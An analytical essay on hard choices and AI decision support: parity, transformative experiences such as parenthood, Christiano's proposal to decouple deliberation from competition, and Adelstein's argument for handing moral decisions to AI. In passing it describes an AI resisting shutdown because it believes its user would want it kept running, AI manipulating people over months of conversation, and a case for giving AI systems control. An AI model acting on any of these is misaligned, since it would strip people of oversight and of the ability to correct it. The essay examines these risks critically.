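Some other philosophers think that one option in a hard choice really is better and people don't know which. If so, the first step of the argument should say only that the person can't tell. Chang replies with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream improves the pie but still doesn't make it tastier than the sorbet. This reply works well for desserts, because people are the authority on what tastes good to them now, but it is less convincing for careers, since nobody can sample 30 years of each before choosing. Chang answers that people can still be certain enough for practical purposes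 that neither career is better, although this is harder when the stakes are high.

The dispute affects what a chatbot can do to help. Information may settle the choice for someone who is torn between two careers because she doesn't know what a junior lawyer's working week is like, but it won't if the careers are on a par. She may write "I can't decide" in either case, so those words alone don't show whether information would help.

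### Committing to an option

Chang argues that people can act rationally even when options are on a par, because there are two kinds of reasons. Given reasons come from facts outside the person's will, such as a job's salary. A person creates will-based reasons by committing to something. When someone commits to a partner, for example, the partner's needs become reasons for her in a way they weren't before. Similarly, the person torn between careers can commit to intellectual excitement and so give herself a new reason to choose philosophy. Given reasons limit which options she can support in this way.

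She may also drift, for example by going into law because it is the easiest path or would please her parents. Chang considers this rational too, but the drifter doesn't stand behind any feature of the choice.

Committing to an option differs from arbitrarily picking it because commitment gives a person a reason to keep to that option later. If a law firm makes a slightly better offer next year, someone who has committed to philosophy has a reason to turn it down that someone who merely picked philosophy lacks. But this account can still look circular, because if nothing favours excitement over security, then nothing favours committing to excitement, and the commitment itself may seem arbitrary. On Chang's view, nothing outside a person's will explains why she should commit to one career in the first place.

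Villiger thinks AI can help with commitment in two ways. Talking to an LLM about medicine and philosophy might lead someone to realise that she wants to take responsibility for other people's well-being. Or she might read in its reply that a philosopher pursues truth whether or not it is useful, and adopt that aim as her own. One objection is that the AI then becomes the author of her decision. Villiger agrees that simply doing what ChatGPT recommends would not be commitment, but thinks that an LLM produces text rather than reasons, and that a sentence becomes her reason only when she recognises it as a reason and endorses it.

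That distinction is sensible but hard to apply in practice. Suppose the accountant's two jobs are on a par, and a chatbot writes, "You'd become someone who takes her chances." She likes the sentence and accepts the new job. She may have committed or deferred, and may not know which. Rahman and colleagues found a temporary shift in values, so the sentence might have appealed to her less the next morning. She could ask the chatbot for an equally good sentence about staying, wait two days and see which one she still endorses.

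AI systems that learn from people's behaviour can also mistake a commitment for a preference. If tennis and football are on a par for someone and she commits to tennis, she will keep choosing it, just as if she had always preferred it. A chatbot that remembers her choices could then tell her that tennis suits her better, when her values left the choice up to her. Villiger suggests programming AI to flag possible cases of parity, for instance when the values at stake differ in kind and neither clearly outweighs the other.

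### Becoming a parent

The accountant has moved to a new city before, so she has some idea of what another move would be like. Suppose she and her partner are also wondering whether to have a child. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that people can't make this choice rationally in the usual way, by imagining what having a child would be like.

Paul starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a scientist called Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows all the science of colour but has never seen any, so she doesn't know what seeing red is like. Paul adds that Mary therefore can't know whether she would find it joyful or frightening, or how strongly she would feel, so she can't put a value on it.

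Paul argues that having a first child puts people in Mary's position. The experience is epistemically transformative, meaning it teaches them something they could learn only by having it. For most people it is also personally transformative, because it changes what they care about. Experience with other people's children is too different from having one's own to be a guide. Cautious rules, such as choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, don't help either, because they also require people to assign a value to each outcome.

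*Transformative Choice* (Paul, 2015), a reply to critics, restricts this conclusion to decisions based on what someone thinks parenthood would be like for them. People could still decide on other grounds, such as moral ones or, as in the past, the need for an heir. But Paul thinks most people today want to decide by what parenthood would be like, and that this unknown might outweigh everything else.

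### Whether data on similar people could fill the gap

Villiger gives several reasons why an AI with records of millions of parents can't supply the missing value. One is that utility, the number that decision theory uses for value, has no natural scale. A parent's utility of 80 means nothing to the accountant unless two fixed points link their scales, as the freezing and boiling points of water link Celsius to Fahrenheit. Ratings such as "liked" and "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people may use the words differently. Inferring preferences from behaviour won't work either, because the people who chose to have children didn't know what they were choosing.

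Villiger argues that personal data don't solve the problem. Bioethicists have proposed a "personalised patient preference predictor", which would use someone's emails and posts to estimate what treatment they would want if they could no longer say. A similar system might detect that the accountant watches a lot of baby videos. But it could predict nothing from this without a generalisation drawn from other people, such as that people who watch more baby videos value parenthood more. The prediction therefore rests either on other people's experience of parenthood or on the accountant's own experience of something else.

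The strongest objection is that people can estimate how good an experience would be without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, imagine a fairground "Mystery Closet" that gives visitors an experience they have never had. Thousands have tried it and all greatly valued it, so a newcomer has excellent evidence that she would like it, even though she has no idea what happens inside. Likewise, people who have never been tortured can be sure that they would hate it.

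Mixed reports can also guide a choice. Dougherty and colleagues give the example of durian, a fruit that half of those who try it quite like and half find slightly nauseating. If someone values a pleasant taste at 10 and mild nausea at −6, trying it has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. They can work this out from how much they like pleasant food and dislike nausea, without knowing what durian tastes like.

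Villiger's complaint that the prediction isn't based on the accountant's own values seems a weak reply to this objection. Evidence from other people can be evidence about her, just as a drug trial on strangers is evidence about how the drug will affect her blood pressure. Villiger accepts this elsewhere in the paper, where someone who has never had an allergic reaction to shellfish uses other people's descriptions to judge how bad it would be. Imprecise ratings don't rule out a rational choice either, since Villiger accepts that ordinary people can choose rationally with approximate values.

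Villiger's doubts about the data are better founded. Nobody can observe the life a parent would have had without a child, and parents also differ from people without children, often because they wanted children more. Paul cites surveys in which parents with children at home were less satisfied with life on average than people without children, but also a study in which fathers were more satisfied and mothers were not. Dougherty and colleagues agree that evidence about parenthood is sparse and messy, but they point out that the same problem affects decisions involving nothing new and that better studies could reduce it.

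According to *Transformative Experience*, Villiger's (2024) review of the debate, Paul makes an exception along these lines, allowing people to rely on science when it predicts the value of an experience very accurately, as it does for the long-term harm of taking heroin. The review also cites a meta-analysis in which people predicted their feelings about transformative events no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. It describes Villiger's earlier argument that testimony, combined with reflection on one's desires, can make a transformative choice rational. If so, an AI that gathered relevant testimony should be able to help. The 2026 claim therefore seems too strong as a claim about what AI could ever do, although it may hold for parenthood with today's data.

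Paul has a further objection that better data would not remove. Suppose Sally has always thought that a child would make her happy, but decides against having one solely because statistics suggest otherwise. Paul finds this bizarre because Sally's own feelings play no part in her decision. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) describes a similar worry about following advice from people who know you well and have had the experience, since you might be acting on their values instead of your own. Dougherty and colleagues reply that a choice is authentic if it aims to satisfy one's own preferences, wherever the evidence comes from. On their view, Sally has learned that she was probably wrong about what would make her happy.

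### Whose preferences count

This reply works if Sally's preferences stay the same. If parenthood changes them, a prediction of how she would feel doesn't settle what she should do. Suppose a perfect AI tells the accountant how she would rate each life out of 100.

| | Life with a child | Life without a child |
|---|---|---|
| By the values she has now | 50 | 70 |
| By the values she would have as a parent | 80 | 40 |

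A woman is deciding whether to have a child. If she doesn't have one, she will keep her present values and rate her life at 70. If she does, her values will change and she will rate her life at 80. She would be glad of her choice either way. Having a child would leave her more satisfied later, but she would be choosing a life that she now considers worse.

She could compromise by giving weight *w* to her present values and 1 − *w* to those she would have as a parent:

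value of having a child = 50*w* + 80(1 − *w*)

value of not having one = 70*w* + 40(1 − *w*)

The two are equal when *w* is two-thirds. If her present values get less weight than that, she should have a child. The AI has supplied all four ratings, but more ratings wouldn't determine *w*, because *w* is a judgement about how much her present self should bind her future self. Standard decision theory uses only current preferences, which in effect sets *w* at 1. Villiger cites several rival accounts and regards the question as open. Dougherty and colleagues also treat it as a genuine problem, separate from not knowing what an experience is like.

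People can't decide what to choose just by asking whether they would be satisfied afterward. Dougherty and colleagues quote an example from Paul in which a vegetarian is turned into a vampire against her will and now loves it. Her delight doesn't show that she should have agreed beforehand. But people can't always go by their present preferences either, or a teenager who despises office work would have no reason to care that she may want a pension at 60.

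Villiger also considers a "digital twin", an LLM trained on someone's personal data and then altered to represent her as a parent. Talking to it might make her future self feel less like a stranger. Villiger doubts that this would work better than talking to a real parent who was once much like her, and notes that how parenthood changes someone depends partly on the child. Even an accurate twin would represent only the values she would have as a parent, not the ones she has now.

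Villiger says that AI can't answer how much weight the future self should get because the question is normative, meaning that it concerns what should count rather than what will happen. An LLM could still set out the arguments for each view, as a philosophy teacher might, and the accountant could find one convincing. The greater danger is that the LLM will answer the question without saying so. "Most people like you were glad they had children" sounds like a plain report, but as advice it gives all the weight to the future self. Such an answer could affect the accountant's decision, since many participants in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues said they had followed a chatbot's advice on careers or relationships. A better reply would give the forecast, say how uncertain it is, and add that the accountant may not now want to become the person who would be glad.

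## Leaving competition to AI while people deliberate

Choices like these take time, but the accountant had to decide about the job quickly because the firm could offer it to someone else. Whole societies also face competitive pressure to decide quickly. A government that wants to consider how far to automate its army has to do so while its rivals are automating theirs. In 2021, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their users intend), proposed letting AI systems handle the competition so that people can work out what they want at their own pace.

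### Rivals who leave the contest to AI

Christiano counts thinking, learning and settling disagreements as deliberation, and making money, campaigning, advertising and fighting wars as competition. He worries that people under pressure to win will adopt whichever ideas spread most easily and hand decisions to whichever AI system is ready first. With time and safety, they could adopt views they really believe and delegate only to systems whose judgement they trust more than their own.

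Suppose two rivals, Alice and Bob, both want time to think. They could agree to stop competing, but they would have to halt much of their economic development as well as any fighting, since either could later use new wealth against the other. Or they could compete now and think later, but years of competing would change them both. Christiano suggests that each instead have an AI system earn money, provide protection and gain influence in the meantime. Once Alice and Bob know what they want, they tell their systems how to use that influence. Christiano calls this decoupling deliberation from competition. If it worked perfectly, their conclusions would not depend on how the competition was going.

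Decoupling would let the accountant spend two years deciding whether she wants a child without falling behind at work. Christiano was thinking of much larger questions, such as what humanity should do with its long-term future. He imagined people deliberating for ten years or more, though he added that this might not be realistic.

The AI systems would have to be aligned. Otherwise Alice might need a powerful system to keep up with Bob and later find it competing with her.

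### What the strategy-stealing assumption promises

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) explains why people who haven't decided what they want need not lose to a rival with a fixed goal. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one with goals that people don't share) could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence that people can decide later how to use. "Stealing" is a term from game theory and doesn't require people to copy the AI's actual moves.

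Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The people divide into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources and an aligned AI as capable as the unaligned one. All 100 parties have equal resources and equally good strategies, so each can expect 1% of the influence over the future. Together, people can expect 99%, although none of them has yet decided what to do with it.

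This result depends on the aligned systems competing as well as the unaligned AI. If the unaligned AI doubled its resources every year while the others grew theirs by 50%, its share would rise from 1% to about 15% after ten years and 76% after twenty.

Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but he considers it close enough to work with, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to build aligned AI. Another is that people want to enjoy some of their resources now. If people had 99 units and invested a tenth of them, while an unaligned AI had 1 unit and invested all of it, the AI's eventual share would be about 9%. A minority could also threaten to destroy the world unless it got half of everything, a strategy that the majority can't usefully copy. But a majority can also tax those who save more, or stop a minority from doing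 something dangerous.

Even if the assumption holds, it only ensures that people have influence. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies, pointed out in the comments on Christiano's post that a good outcome also depends on how they use it. Decoupling competition from deliberation therefore needs four further premises: AI can compete without knowing its users' final values, it can shield users from manipulation, users will spend the time well, and they can judge the advice they get.

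### Competing before people know what they want

An AI system could start securing money and safety before its users have settled on a purpose, because both are useful for almost any purpose. Dai mainly objects that people make mistakes about what is useful. An AI that respects its users' short-term preferences will act on those mistakes too, while an unaligned AI plans far ahead and exploits them. He compares this to playing chess against a far stronger machine. He might see that his opponent was getting the better position but be unable to stop it unless he let his own AI choose every move.

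Christiano replied that he meant preferences closer to "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" than to "start a car company". An AI with that instruction could use everything it knew about which resources would matter. Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower preferences, such as fixing a particular bug. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow preferences to argue that the AI would be safe and on broad ones to argue that it could compete. Christiano said that the narrow versions were steps in training and that the finished system would be more capable.

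Another problem with the broad instruction is that working out what someone means by it may itself take deliberation. Suppose the accountant tells her AI to keep her options open while she thinks about having a child. It could find her a job with longer hours, since savings are useful whatever she decides. But the hours might strain her relationship enough to eliminate one of the options. The AI can't tell whether she would count that as keeping her options open unless it knows how she weighs money against her partner, which is part of what she wanted time to work out.

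Christiano answers that the AI should follow the preferences its user would have on reflection. This resembles Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, except that the AI has to predict what she would conclude and act on that prediction. Dai objects that the AI could learn the wrong way of reflecting. It might decide that she would, on reflection, want it to keep running, and so resist when she tried to switch it off. Christiano accepts that people may want AI systems to always remain open to correction as a safeguard, even if reflection would sometimes favour something else.

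Christiano also suggests that an uncertain AI can get into a good position and ask the user later. That seems right for decisions that can wait, but the AI must recognise which decisions would close off something its user cares about. If it stops to ask about too many of them, it will fall behind rivals that never ask.

### Filtering out manipulation

If an AI acts on whatever the accountant eventually decides, anyone who can change her mind can redirect the AI. Christiano expects other AI systems to screen most of what people read. These systems would block a message, attach a warning or explain the error it was likely to cause. Senders might also have to put down a deposit, which they would lose if the message proved harmful.

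Christiano's main argument is that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. Suppose an attacker's AI writes a thousand messages and sends the one most likely to make the accountant distrust her partner. If her own AI is equally capable, it can also predict that effect and warn her. She would then have much less need to spot the manipulation herself, which matters because most people in the experiments with biased writing assistants didn't notice the bias. Christiano compares the problem to computer security and doesn't think it is especially hard in principle, though he says it may be too hard for civilisation to cope with in practice.

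Dai has in mind an attack that is harder to spot, in which an AI steers a person towards a chosen conclusion through what looks like an ordinary conversation about ethics, perhaps over months. If the argument contains a philosophical mistake, the person and their own AI may both be unable to find it, because nobody has a reliable method for telling good philosophical reasoning from bad.

Christiano replied that the defending AI would notice errors accumulating in one direction. If an honest friend were equally likely to make a remark for or against having children, five remarks in favour in a row would happen by chance only once in 32 conversations, and would be suspicious. But an honest friend might also make five such remarks if most of the good reasons really favour having children. Christiano concedes that the defender may be unable to tell these cases apart when the right answer depends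 on things that other people know and the defender doesn't. He would prefer people to put off most of their moral deliberation until the most dangerous period of competition is over.

Filters could also do harm. Dai imagines one that flags anything a person would not normally say. If the accountant concluded after a year's thought that loyalty mattered less to her than she had believed, her sister's filter might treat the change as a sign of manipulation and block her messages. People's moral views could then develop only in directions that the filters allowed. Christiano would rather have the AI judge a message by its likely effects than by whether it is in character, but he agrees that in the hardest cases his approach would look much like the one Dai describes.

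### Using the time well

More time doesn't guarantee better thinking, and in the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues it did little for people who had started with a chatbot. Dai worries about much longer periods. He suggests that people reason as well as they do partly because of competition. In his account, the habits of argument that came out of the European Enlightenment spread because societies that adopted them became richer and stronger, and others copied them to keep up or avoid conquest. Without that pressure, standards of reasoning might drift as fashions do. People also argue partly to win status and allies, and it is unclear what would motivate them to argue once AI systems did the competing.

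Christiano shares some of this worry. Normally, a community that reasons badly is outcompeted by others with more accurate beliefs. Under decoupling, it would keep its resources whatever it concluded, and could use them for projects that nobody really likes. He calls the loss of this check scary but still favours decoupling on balance. He suggests keeping some harmless forms of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live.

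Dai thought that failures of deliberation would probably destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. He thought competition might prevent about half of the first group and few of the second, which would save roughly five percentage points of that value. Neither has much evidence for these guesses. Christiano sees little sign in history of societies becoming permanently worse at reasoning. Dai doesn't claim direct evidence of permanent decline, but he thinks public debate has become much worse in recent years.

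The contest could also affect a long deliberation, so the two would be less separate than the word "decoupling" suggests. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an even chance of ending up with 90% of the resources. While neither knows who will win, both have good reason to agree that the winner should treat the loser generously. If they are still talking when Alice wins, she has much less reason to agree. Christiano suggests that they could promise at the start not to look at the result until they reach an agreement, but he calls such solutions weird and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

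### Judging the adviser

People would presumably consult AI systems while they deliberate. Dai fears that they will come under the influence of advisers that are extremely convincing but poor at philosophy. Bad advice could go uncorrected for a long time, since choices about values rarely bring clear feedback. People might also ask AI systems to protect their present values from change, which would prevent improvement as well as corruption. Christiano considers this kind of lock-in one of the largest dangers that would remain after alignment, and would restrict some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible.

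In June 2026 Dai discussed these problems with Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They considered whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. They also asked whether people need to solve "metaphilosophy" (the study of what philosophical reasoning is and when it works) before trusting AI with crucial questions about the long-run future. Finally, they discussed whether a good future requires people to converge on the same philosophical views or only to have well-designed institutions.

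On the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai writes that most people lack both the cognitive capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that AI will probably make this worse or not improve it enough. In a post in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he adds that society may be unable to reduce some risks to an acceptable level without pausing AI development for decades. Christiano's proposal was meant to make such a pause less necessary.

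The comment about capacity seems too sweeping as an objection to letting people deliberate. Someone who has never read philosophy may still know that she wants a child, and may know it better than an adviser could. The objection is stronger for the questions that concern Dai most, such as which beings can suffer, because a person's own experience is little help with them and a wrong answer could affect a great many others.

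### The case for handing over the decisions too

In June 2026 Forethought also published *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post by the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog (2026). Adelstein reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Christiano. He argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones, and that these systems should keep examining their values and change them in response to good arguments.

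Adelstein gives three main reasons. Developers can train AI to be kinder and more conscientious than evolution made people. AI will become better than people at difficult decisions, such as how to divide up resources in space. And technology may soon move so fast that human decisions come too late.

Adelstein argues that before any handover, people should have strong evidence that the AI systems are aligned, good at philosophy, consistent in their preferences and willing to revise their values. The systems should also have proved themselves on less important decisions, such as running a company. If the handover comes early, it should ideally be reversible. He also suggests a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system while AI systems decide what happens farther away.

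Christiano wants people to keep the decisions about values and consult AI where it helps. Adelstein accepts this as a temporary stage but thinks it would waste most of AI's wisdom, because people ignore moral advice they don't like. For example, those who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. This is a serious challenge to decoupling, which could give people time to reach good conclusions but couldn't make people act on them. But people sometimes ignore advice because they sense that something is wrong with it, and a full handover would remove that check.

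Adelstein also argues that letting people overrule a wiser AI would be like letting a beginner veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. But Carlsen and the beginner agree on what counts as winning, while people disagree about what counts as living well. The comparison works better if moral questions have true answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If they don't, Adelstein would have AI follow a compromise among the views people would hold after reflection. The AI would then have to predict where human deliberation would lead, so Dai's objection to Christiano applies again.

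It would also be hard to check whether an AI met Adelstein's conditions. A well-run company is evidence that its managers are competent, but its profits are little evidence that they have good values. Adelstein suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems surpass the best human philosophers, but they may not be able to recognise work better than their own. According to Forethought's summary of a conversation between Adelstein and Moorhouse, Moorhouse doubted that AI systems could evaluate their own philosophy well enough to solve this problem. In a follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Adelstein acknowledges that philosophical answers generally can't be verified, but still thinks AI is reasonably likely to become good at finding them.

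### The public dispute of November 2026

A version of this argument soon reached the heads of AI companies. On 25 November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a debate over whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), the Axios report said that some people at Anthropic believed sufficiently advanced systems could eventually take over some decisions.

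Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against losing "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and society should not trade self-determination for efficiency or security. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026).

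None of these leaders publicly defended giving up human control, so their stated positions are closer to Christiano's than to Adelstein's. Castro notes that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate two questions in the dispute: whether machines should govern people, and how much work and decision-making people should let machines do on their own. Christiano's proposal would make them even harder to separate, because an AI system that only earned money for its users and protected them would still decide which industries to build and which threats to answer. Those decisions would limit what people could choose once they had finished deliberating.
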